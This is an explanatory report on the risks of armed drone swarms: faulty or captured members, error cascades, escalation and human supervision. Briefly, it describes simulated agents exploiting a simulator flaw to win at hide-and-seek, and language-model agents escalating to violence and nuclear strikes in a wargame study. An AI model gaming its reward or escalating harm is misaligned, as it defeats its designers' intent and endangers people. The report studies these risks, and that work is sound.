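With plain averaging, a single faulty robot typically added more than 10 percentage points to the honest robots' error. W-MSR tolerated up to about three faulty robots. With the blockchain and seven faulty robots, the error stayed low in runs of fixed length but averaged about 20 percentage points in runs that ended as soon as the robots agreed.

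Part of the blockchain's advantage comes from how the researchers measured error. They read the result from one randomly chosen robot. With the two averaging methods, this was sometimes a faulty robot with an answer of zero, while every robot with a blockchain, faulty or not, held the same estimate.

The blockchain also limits Sybil attacks, in which one robot invents many identities so that its reports are counted more than once, because new identities have no tokens to pay deposits with. A military swarm could prevent such attacks more simply by giving each drone its own key before take-off and accepting only those keys.

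Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) developed the idea further in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. According to Robohub's article of the same title (2023), experiments with real and simulated robots showed that a swarm could neutralise harmful members without human help.

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm whose robots could vote members out. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs itself by rules stored on a blockchain. Each robot listed the members it suspected, and any robot on at least half of the lists had to leave. The simulations began with 12 robots, and newcomers joined as others left. A newcomer had to contribute either one or ten acceptable reports before it could vote.

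In the harshest test, all 12 original robots were honest and every newcomer was harmful. With the one-report rule, the newcomers voted out honest robots, and harmful robots reached 100 per cent of the swarm. The blockchain could then stall, because too few of the original robots were left to add blocks, and without new blocks no robot could be expelled. With the ten-report rule, the harmful share still reached 80 per cent but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more harmful robots were joining. Zakir and colleagues ran each of the four settings ten times in simulation and once with real robots. The real-robot runs started with eight robots each and showed a broadly similar pattern.

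The votes also expelled honest robots. White tiles lay in clusters, so an honest robot in an unusual spot could report values that looked false. In a military swarm, the same error would remove a working drone, perhaps the only one with a clear view.

The deposit method's fixed filter had a different weakness. When Zakir and colleagues simulated eight robots, half of them harmful from the start, the false reports set the first estimate. The filter accepted only values close to that estimate, so it rejected the honest robots that joined later. Harmful robots could also report values just inside the filter's limit and gradually lower the estimate.

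### What authentication and intrusion detection cost

Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Each drone signs its messages with a secret key, and the others check the signature. A time or serial number inside the message lets them reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and replayed. These checks don't show that the content is true. A captured drone still has its key, so it can sign false reports, such as the false intruder positions that the commander accepted in the perimeter-defence experiment.

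A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes. If 60 drones each send ten signed reports a second, the signatures add about 38 kilobytes a second to the network's traffic, and each drone has to check 590 signatures a second. Sharing one secret key across the swarm allows shorter codes and faster checks, but anyone who captures one drone can then use its key to forge messages from all of them.

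Intrusion detection looks for unusual network traffic instead. Alruwaili and Tunc (2026), in *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation*, tested a system on five Raspberry Pi 4 units, which are small and often serve as drones' mission computers. Each unit trained a small neural network on its own share of recorded drone traffic and sent the model, but not the traffic, to a central server. The server averaged the five models, refined the result using a larger one, and sent it back. The system recognised normal traffic and three kinds of attack with about 98.6 per cent accuracy. Two of the attacks flood the network with messages, and in the third an intruder intercepts the traffic between a drone and its ground station.

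That accuracy figure combines false alarms with missed attacks. If the same error rate applied to normal traffic, 1,000 harmless samples would set off 14 alarms. The test also didn't include false reports from a genuine member of the swarm, whose traffic would look normal.

The defences compare as follows. The figures for the blockchain come from Strobel and colleagues' simulation of 2020, and those for intrusion detection from the five small computers:

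| Defence | Bandwidth | Time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 64 bytes a message | A short check on arrival | One check for every message received |
| Byzantine agreement | Every unit's value goes to all the others, repeatedly | At least f + 1 rounds of messages | Light |
| Discarding extremes | Same as plain averaging | Slower to agree than plain averaging | Light |
| Blockchain | About 150 bytes an entry, and some kilobytes a second to stay in step | A new estimate about every 45 seconds | Constant puzzle-solving, and 6.8 megabytes of storage |
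| Intrusion detection | About 250 kilobytes sent and 250 received per unit over ten training rounds | About 19 seconds of training a round | 12 per cent of the processor during training |

The blockchain's biggest problem in combat is that it is slow. An intruder flying at 20 metres a second covers 900 metres in the 45 seconds between two estimates. The robots also began without tokens, and at the average rate in the simulation a robot needed about 160 seconds to earn enough for its first deposit. This makes a blockchain more suitable for less urgent decisions, such as which robots belong to the swarm, than for tracking targets.

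Once the members identify a captured drone, they can cancel its key, but the cancellation has to travel by radio. In a divided swarm, a group that doesn't receive the cancellation keeps accepting the captured drone's reports as genuine.

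## How coordination can spread and multiply a mistake

A swarm can attack the wrong object without enemy interference. When one classifier makes an ordinary mistake, the links that the machines use to coordinate can spread it to the shared map, the allocation of tasks and the attack.

### From one wrong label to four attacks

Suppose a truck loaded with irrigation pipes passes one of twelve drones, and the drone's software labels it a rocket launcher. Each later step can enlarge the mistake or stop it:

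| Step | How the mistake grows | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The software gives the pipes a score of 0.93 for "rocket launcher" | Report "unknown" when the image differs too much from the training data |
| Share | Eleven other drones receive "launcher, hostile" without the picture | Send the evidence too, marked as a single sighting |
| Allocate | Launchers are valuable targets, so the swarm assigns four attackers | Send a drone with a different sensor to look before assigning any attackers |
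| Search | The software expects launchers to travel together, so it needs less evidence against the next truck | Change that expectation only after independent confirmation |
| Act | All four drones dive within seconds of one another | Send one first, and let it break off if the closer view contradicts the label |

The search for more launchers can produce new mistakes. The software might conclude from the first truck that half the vehicles nearby are hostile, instead of one in ten. If the earlier classifier then flags a second truck carrying pipes, the software will calculate a 90 per cent chance that the truck is hostile, instead of 50 per cent.

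A late check can still prevent the attack. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how the crew of an American F-15E over Serbia in April 1999 was steering a guided weapon towards the reported position of a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing clearly identifiable as a radar.

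A drone working alone could have made the same mistake about the truck, but it could have attacked only with its own weapons, and its label wouldn't have affected what other drones expected to see. On the other hand, no other drone would have had a chance to correct it. Suppose 1,000 harmless vehicles pass, and the classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of them. Isolated drones attack whatever they flag, while the swarm sends four drones against each target:

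| Arrangement | Harmless vehicles attacked | Drones used against them |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated drones | 100 | 100 |
| Swarm that acts on one flag | 100 | 400 |
| Swarm that needs two flags, with overlapping errors | 50 | 200 |
| Swarm that needs two flags, with independent errors | 10 | 40 |

In the overlapping case, 5 per cent of harmless objects fool both classifiers, the same figure as earlier. Requiring a second look still halves the number of harmless vehicles attacked. This is a good reason to share information, provided that the swarm waits for the second view before it allocates attackers. But waiting takes time, and more enemies escape because both classifiers recognise only 81 per cent of hostile objects, while one alone recognises 90 per cent.

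### One flaw in every machine

Scharre's argument about operational risk concerns what he calls damage potential, the harm a system could do after it begins to fail and before a person corrects it. That harm depends on the system's weapons, speed and reach, and on how quickly someone can notice the failure and act.

He compares the effects of the same targeting fault in four weapons that attack radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen, so the fault can cause one wrong attack before the crew stops firing. A Harpy, a drone that finds radars and dives into them, can search for more than two and a half hours. It too can hit only one wrong target, but that target could be anywhere in a wide area, and the crew may be unable to recall the drone. In a hypothetical reusable drone that needs approval for each shot, the fault's effects would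 be about as limited as in the HARM. Without that requirement, the drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. If 50 such drones carried four missiles each and shared the fault, they could attack up to 200 wrong targets.

People also make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. If 1,000 gunners each have a 1 per cent chance of firing on a friend on any given day, they make about ten such mistakes a day, scattered along the front. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one program make no mistakes in clear weather but all fire on a friend when it snows, which happens one day in 100. The average is still ten a day, but the first 1,000 mistakes all come on the first day of snow, before anyone knows about the flaw. This is a common-mode error, in which one cause makes many units fail together.

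Scharre describes a real failure of this kind in which no shots were fired. Eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment crossed the International Date Line, and all their onboard computer systems shut down. Engineers knew where the line was, but their tests had not revealed how the software would react to it.

His wider argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that any system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in unexpected ways. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads from part to part before anyone can intervene. A swarm whose hostile labels immediately trigger attacks is tightly coupled. Requiring a second look or adding a deliberate delay loosens the coupling.

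Scharre's argument explains why rare failures could be very large, but it doesn't estimate how rare they would be. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* judged the real risk from commonly feared dangers to be low, partly because people who raise them overlook the larger process within which armed forces use weapons. This reply is convincing where planners, intelligence staff and pilots each examine a target, but less so for a swarm that finds, labels and attacks targets by itself, because software has replaced much of that process.

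### When the response creates the evidence

A swarm that investigates a suspect can also change how the suspect behaves. Suppose a drone dives towards the truck for a better view, and the frightened driver speeds off. The software may treat this as enemy behaviour, although the drone caused it.

Suppose that 60 per cent of enemy drivers speed away when a drone dives at them, and so do 50 per cent of civilians. Only 5 per cent of civilians drive like that when nothing disturbs them. Software that uses the 5 per cent figure calculates a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12. If the chance that the truck is hostile was 50 per cent after the first flag, this ratio raises it to 92 per cent. The correct ratio of 60/50, or 1.2, raises it to only 55 per cent.

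The swarm may then send more drones, which frighten other people nearby. After the attack, a burning fuel tank might look like exploding ammunition and seem to confirm the original label. Designers can weaken this loop by recording what the drones did just before each observation, but they also need data on how civilians react to drones, which is harder to collect than pictures of trucks.

Armed people may shoot at a friendly machine that tracks or approaches them. In 2003, an American pilot attacked a friendly Patriot radar that was tracking him. If the software behind the radar had treated his attack as confirmation that he was hostile, each side would have had evidence against a friend. A patrol that shoots at an approaching friendly drone could likewise give the drone evidence that the patrol is hostile.

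### Group behaviour that nobody programmed

Emergent behaviour is a pattern that arises when many units interact, although no unit has a rule for it. Some emergent patterns, such as flocking, are useful, but designers may not foresee others. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a surprising case in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which two teams of software agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and otherwise the seekers scored.

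Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps first. The seekers then discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent move itself while holding the box beneath it. Every agent was still doing what its score rewarded, but the researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this.

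A swarm trained in simulation could likewise learn to score well in ways its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Hand-written rules can also cause failures when they combine. In the simulated flocks described earlier, a hostile signal gave one drone a false position, which made a neighbour crash. A faulty receiver could in principle do the same.

Adding drones does not always help. Clark and colleagues note that performance can level off or fall as a group of robots grows, for instance when robots gathering objects crowd one another. They found that intuition and simple calculations often fail to predict the group size at which this begins.

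### Two swarms and the flash crash

When two automated forces face each other, each one's response can trigger the next response from the other. Let a be the average number of attacks with which one side answers each attack, and b the same number for its opponent. The exchange grows if

a × b > 1

Suppose one side fires a single shot by mistake, and both sides answer each attack with an average of 1.5 attacks. The tenth reply consists of about 58 attacks and brings the total to about 171. At ten seconds a reply, this takes less than two minutes. If both sides answer with 0.8, the exchange ends after about five attacks on average. One side can stop the growth alone by lowering its rate of reply enough. If it answers with 0.5 while its opponent still answers with 1.5, the product of the two rates is 0.75. Because this is below 1, the fighting fades, but the restrained side suffers more attacks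 than it makes.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a speculative work on how AI could lead to human extinction, describes an extreme version in which countries defend their borders with millions of drones programmed with "red lines". One violation triggers an automatic response that crosses a deeper line on the other side, and so on until the war is global. The mechanism is the same as in the formula, but real drones run out of ammunition, and governments could choose rules that make the exchange fade.

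Scharre compares this danger to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in a matter of minutes. In Foreign Policy (2018) he used the term "flash war" for the military equivalent. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the US regulators' account of how the crash developed:

1. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
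2. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Less than 1 per cent of the day's initial volume of offers to buy remained.
3. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds.
4. When trading resumed, prices stabilised. By 3:08 the contracts had nearly regained their earlier price.

The pace rule created a feedback loop because the program sold faster when trading was heavier, even if its own sales had caused some of that trading. The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to intervene. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange operator CME, reported that the market fell 12.75 points, roughly 1 per cent, in about half a second just before trading paused.

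The comparison holds best for automated rules that react to signals from other automated rules. Scharre notes that competitors keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the algorithms will interact. Armies have even stronger reasons to keep theirs secret.

But fast machines trading with each other were only part of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. These traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the sale. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fastest traders had contributed to the crash but not caused it. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. A swarm's designers should therefore worry about slow rules without an upper limit as well as fast opponents.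 A rule that sends more drones wherever there is more activity could resemble the selling program, because the drones themselves add to the activity.

Because military swarms have to move physically, they act more slowly than trading programs, which react in thousandths of a second. A drone flying at 20 metres a second needs more than four minutes to cover 5 kilometres. But forces already within range of each other can jam, lock on and shoot within seconds. Military actions are also much harder to reverse than trades. A missile strike cannot be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades of 2010.

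The five-second pause worked because it stopped all trading in the contract at once. Scharre's main reservation about his own comparison is that war has no regulator who can do this. A swarm that stops when its enemy does not may lose the fight, so its commander has a reason to set the limit that triggers a pause too high. A partial pause would be less dangerous for the side that uses it. The swarm could still shoot down incoming drones but would not attack new targets or cross a boundary, which would lower the number of attacks in each reply. Such limits may also trigger often. Scharre reports that more than 1,000 of the market's automatic circuit breakers tripped on one day in August 2015. An enemy who learned how to trigger a swarm's limit could halt the swarm at a chosen moment.

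### What wargames and simulations contribute

Historical data on how autonomous weapons affect a crisis are lacking. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, acknowledges the concern that researchers may mistake projections for data, but argues that defence planners have long relied on evidence-based prediction.

Drawing partly on a RAND wargame, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that machine decisions could cause inadvertent escalation because they are fast, differ from human thinking and are unfamiliar to the people who rely on them. They recommended testing each new system's potential to cause escalation and playing out more scenarios in wargames. Such games can reveal a plausible route to escalation, but people decide how the imaginary machines behave, and a few games can't show how often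 escalation would happen that way.

For another RAND study, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to run two experiments on smaller battles, with company-sized American and Russian forces. They changed the rules and combat statistics to compare remotely operated vehicles with fully autonomous ones, and to represent vehicles whose software improved their picture of the battlefield. Such a game is useful for examining tactics, but it can't reveal a software failure that its rules don't include.

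In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues replaced the players with large language models. Agents run by five ready-made models governed eight imaginary nations, with options ranging from trade talks and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), arms races emerged even from neutral starting conditions.

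The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, so their rates of escalation may not apply to current models. The experiment also tested national policy decisions made from text, not drones dividing up targets. Its setting may have influenced the results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that the level of abstraction in a wargame affects how much moral judgment it involves, so it bases its own scenario and choices on military precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

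On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning software reported five incoming American missiles. According to Scharre, the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. *Machine Failing* (2024) notes that accidents with computerised early warning produced numerous nuclear near misses during the Cold War. These cases are good evidence that false labels reach decision-makers in a crisis, but weaker evidence about what a swarm would do, because the warning systems did not launch weapons themselves.

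### Why testing is difficult

Suppose a swarm completes 300 independent trials without attacking a wrong target. If it actually failed in 1 per cent of missions, the chance of such a perfect record would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

Three hundred trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A swarm that fails on average once in 200 missions would have a 22 per cent chance of passing this test, and would fail about five times in its next 1,000 missions. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Flying 300 times over the same range, in the same weather and against the same vehicles provides much less information than 300 flights in varied conditions.

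Testers also can't try every combination of behaviours. If 20 units can each be in one of five modes, such as searching, waiting, relaying, attacking and returning, the group has

5^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^13

joint states. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three years, and the count leaves out positions, weather, delayed messages and the order of events. Even rigorous testing leaves between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, according to figures Scharre cites, so a program with a million lines could still contain 100 to 500 errors.

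Engineers can reduce the number of states they need to check. If the units are identical and only the number in each mode matters, there are just 10,626 cases, although positions usually matter in a fight too. If designers limit each unit to two modes instead of five, 20 units have about a million joint states, which the same computer could check in about a second. Simulation also lets testers repeat rare and dangerous situations thousands of times, but they can find only the problems that the simulator's model of the world allows. Clark and colleagues stress that their scaling laws are properties of their simulations, and that researchers still need to check the underlying dynamics on real hardware.

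Run-time limits reduce the need to predict every state the swarm could enter. A small separate program checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks a fixed rule, such as an attack outside an authorised zone. If each of 20 drones may attack only once before someone renews its permission, the swarm can make at most 20 attacks without a renewal, whatever else goes wrong. These individual limits still work when the network splits, but a shared count might not.

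The US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds near bases, combines such limits with human approval. Scharre reports that its software automatically marks no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft and that an operator verifies each target. These limits depend on correct data, since C-RAM can protect an aircraft only if it has the aircraft's location. A limit of 20 attacks still allows 20 wrong ones, and it could leave the swarm unable to defend itself against 40 real attackers.

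### Whether large armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction, would put some swarms in the same category as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In Modern War Institute's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, he applies the label to armed swarms that move and select targets without human control. He has also written a full study, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

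Kallenborn argues that large drone swarms, like existing weapons of mass destruction, combine mass casualties with an inherent inability to spare civilians. The number of drones has no fixed limit, so a large enough swarm could exceed any casualty threshold in a definition. He points to the chip maker Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. He also argues that people could not control thousands of drones individually, and that software can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, or soldiers who can fight from those too badly wounded to do so.

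The Intel flights, like the light shows, are weak evidence of what an armed swarm could do. Conventional weapons can also kill thousands if an army uses enough of them. To kill that many, a swarm would have to get many munitions past the defences, whereas a single nuclear bomb could do it. Kallenborn accepts that air defences, counter-drone systems or even nets could greatly reduce the harm. The closest real example he found was an attack by ten crude drones on a Russian base in Syria in January 2018, and the two sides gave contradictory accounts of the damage.

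His claim about discrimination also depends on where the swarm operates. He notes that software can distinguish warships from civilian vessels on the open sea more easily than soldiers from civilians on land, although distinguishing ships is still difficult. Better recognition would weaken this part of his case, but a swarm would still be dangerous because its owner could order it to kill civilians. The small drones in *Slaughterbots*, the fictional film that opens his article, are frightening because they accurately identify the activists and politicians they are sent to kill.

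Critics also object to the term "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD). War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* recounts their complaint that it equated the chemical and biological weapons Iraq supposedly had with far more dangerous nuclear ones, which made people more afraid than they should have been. The article still defends the term because classification affects which weapons states buy and deploy, and when they use force. Kallenborn cites a count of 20 definitions used by the US government alone. According to *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of his work from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, swarms could cause mass casualties but, unlike nuclear weapons, would probably not be effective strategic deterrents.

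Kallenborn suggests that an attack by 10,000 drones on civilians might justify military intervention by other countries, while an attack by two drones on a military base during a war probably would not. Both attacks could use the same autonomous software, so his distinction depends on the attack's size and target. A label that covered every armed autonomous swarm would put the drones from both attacks in the same class of weapon.

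## How people supervise a swarm

A person who looks at the evidence can stop a swarm from acting on a wrong label. How much evidence they see, and how old it is when the swarm attacks, depends on what they have to decide. They may approve targets individually or in groups, veto attacks within a time limit, or set the area, duration and type of target in advance.

| Arrangement | What the person knows when deciding | What can change before the attack |
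|---|---|---|
| Approve each target | What one object looks like, where it is and how the software labelled it | The object may move, or someone may walk up to it |
| Approve a group | A list of targets, perhaps with a picture of each | Targets late on the list may have left, and other objects may stand in their place |
| Veto within a time limit | The same as for one target, if the person looks in time | The limit may run out first |
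| Set limits in advance | Maps, reports and who is likely to be there, but no individual target | Anyone may enter the area, and the software alone judges what fits the type |

A person who approves each target decides with the most recent information, but a drone may still need several minutes to reach the target. The approval may be out of date by then, unless the person can keep watching and cancel the attack.

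When a person approves targets as a group, small doubts add up. Suppose a list contains 20 targets, each with a 95 per cent chance of being hostile. On average, one of them is not hostile, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are hostile is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Approving them one by one without any further check would give the same result. But a person is more likely to ask for another picture of a doubtful target when looking at it alone than when looking at 20 on a screen.

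When a person supervises by veto, attacks go ahead if that person is too busy to object. Suppose two proposals arrive together, each needs ten seconds of study, and an attack starts after 15 seconds unless the person stops it. The person can review the first target in time, but the second attack starts when they are halfway through reviewing it. If the attacks had needed approval, the second would have waited. A broken radio link has the same effect, because an attack that needs approval can't start without it, but one subject to veto continues if the veto is lost, just as it would if a recall order were lost.

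Limits set in advance apply to objects that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a harmless vehicle that the software would mistake for a rocket launcher enters the area once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 10 per cent if the permission to attack lasts 30 minutes, and 63 per cent if it lasts five hours. More of these vehicles will usually enter a larger area.

In Fink and Westlake's account of Ukraine's drone groups the operator confirms each target, while in other accounts the operator marks only an area.

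### Steering many machines and judging many targets

Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can manage. A simple estimate, which grew out of work at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s, is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

NT is the time a machine can work unattended, and IT is the time a person must then spend on it. If a drone works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the person can attend to six others before the first one needs help again, so the fan-out is seven. If better software lets each drone work alone for ten minutes, the fan-out rises to 61.

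The estimate assumes that the machines need attention one at a time and that switching between them is instant. If the person needs five extra seconds to remember what each drone was doing, the fan-out drops from seven to five. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) stress in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

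An operator can also give one order to many drones. Telling 20 drones to search four streets takes no longer than telling two, if the drones divide the streets among themselves. An operator who can manage seven drones separately might therefore manage seven groups of ten.

Judging targets doesn't get easier in this way, because knowing that one truck is a rocket launcher doesn't show what the next truck is. If 100 drones each propose a target every two and a half minutes, people must review 40 proposals a minute. At ten seconds each, that takes 400 seconds, so the force needs about seven reviewers (400/60 ≈ 6.7). A single reviewer would have 1.5 seconds for each target.

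Even seven reviewers would struggle, because they would be busy 95 per cent of the time. If proposals arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 26 seconds before anyone looks at a target. A truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 390 metres in that time. With an eighth reviewer, the average wait falls to about 4 seconds.

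Identity fusion can shorten the review queue, since five drones that see the same truck should produce one proposal instead of five. But drones that search faster also find more objects, so making a swarm easier to steer can give its reviewers more work.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on how people steer swarms comes from DARPA. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, reports that in DARPA's earlier CODE programme one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. A later programme, OFFSET, aimed to use teams of up to 250 air and ground robots in towns.

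Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one team in OFFSET's final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021 (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the real robots. Most orders were "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, and a central program could choose which robots carried them out. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compared this to a quarterback selecting a play. Because a central program assigned the tasks, the system was closer to one operator with many machines than to a swarm in the strict sense.

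During twelve shifts, software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. A value of 60 or more counted as overload, and 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) reached that level. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts but was usually brief. The longest spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

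That spell came while the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get orders through. Outside pressure also mattered. During a 35-minute visit by important visitors, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. One commander also felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose robots. It had mixed real and simulated drones, so he had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area.

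Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with a clear yes. For steering, that seems fair, but the conditions were favourable in several ways:

- There were only two commanders. Both had helped to develop the system and used its controls for three to eight hours a week.
- Four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with simulated robots only.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team filled in the visual workload from a model of a different task. One commander ranked visual demands as the largest part of his workload.
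- On the visitors' day, the commander used 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The number passed 100 only after the team added 30 simulated ones, and not all of them were active at once.
- Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the central program and told the commander which tactics to use.

The exercise also made it much easier than in combat to tell enemies from non-combatants, which is the skill that matters most for hostile labels. Printed square codes stood in for both groups. A robot's camera read the code, and the software looked up its meaning in a table. The commander never had to decide whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a farmer, so we can learn almost nothing from the 3 per cent figure about the work of judging targets.

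Another OFFSET team tried to show its commander the limits of the swarm's information. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the display used a general symbol for "person" until the swarm had identified the person as a medic, a non-combatant or an enemy. Places that no robot had seen recently faded to magenta over 20 minutes. This would help a commander notice that a street judged empty at noon might not be empty at 12:20. The display also made commanders acknowledge messages, but a commander can click to confirm a warning without considering it.

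### What changes a supervisor's workload

A change in the number of robots can affect how much effort a supervisor feels, even when the task stays the same. Hunt and colleagues showed seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones to 34 people recruited online. In each clip one drone disappeared, and viewers reported its colour and rated their mental effort from 1 to 7. When the group shrank slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report as much effort as usual or more, as if some of the earlier strain remained. When it grew slightly, they tended to report as much as usual or less. These differences disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but increases of that size made people less accurate.

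Hunt and colleagues point out that a real swarm could report a missing drone automatically. Their result is more useful as a warning about reinforcements. If 20 new drones join during an engagement, the supervisor may perform worst just as the swarm becomes more powerful.

In a DARPA contest for robots exploring underground, one team had planned for very little human involvement. But in the first event, held in tunnels, its supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) also reports that the supervisor's workload increased substantially as the fleet grew, until changes to the controls reduced it. The supervisor caught these mistakes with a small fleet, but could have missed them with a larger one.

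Designers can reduce the supervisor's workload by having them mark areas of interest and letting the robots divide up the search. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes such a system at an earlier OFFSET exercise. It argues that each robot would need less of the operator's attention, but the researchers had not yet tested this.

### From five vehicles to a hundred

RUSI's Robert Tollast recalls a 2007 study which predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. Today, he writes, it is possible with 100 drones. The numbers count different things. The older one is a forecast of how many vehicles a person could control reliably, while the newer one is the number that a person can now direct, and Tollast gives neither a task nor an error rate for it.

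The limit could rise so far if commanders mostly give orders to groups and leave the details to software, as they did in OFFSET. Neither number measures how many targets a person can judge. At ten seconds per target, someone directing 100 drones can still examine only six targets a minute, which leaves no time for steering.

The number of operators can also understate how many people a swarm needs. Tollast notes that each Ukrainian drone operator relies on drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly. If a single commander replaced many pilots, the rest of the unit might therefore shrink much less.

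### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy launched a competition worth up to $100 million for software that lets one person direct many kinds of machine. According to DIU (2026), the software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, should turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions that machines can carry out. Companies must pass a series of increasingly difficult tests and drop out if they fail one.

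Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. In the same statement, he said he wanted to act faster to overwhelm opponents. These aims conflict whenever a person needs more time to understand the system than the machines need to act.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample order from the guidance for companies. It tells the machines to hold position and wait for further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A soldier would understand this easily. When given to a swarm, the order sets limits in advance but leaves the software to decide what counts as a threat and what to do when one crosses the line.

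The guidance also requires the software to show when communications are poor, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible because a drone's icon on a map can look current even when the drone has not transmitted for two minutes. The operator would then believe they could still use their veto.

Spoken commands add another source of error. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people familiar with two of the winning bids, who said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no authority over targets. But if the software drops the word "unless" from an order, the drones will follow a different order from the one the person gave. Reading the order back before the drones act would catch many such errors and add a few seconds.

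ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that by November 2026 companies' entries had gone through live testing, and evaluators were considering whether each one reduced the operator's workload. The Pentagon plans to publish results once the competition ends. Workload alone would be a poor measure of control, because software can reduce it either by presenting decisions more clearly or by leaving the person fewer to make.

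### Who chose the targets in two trials

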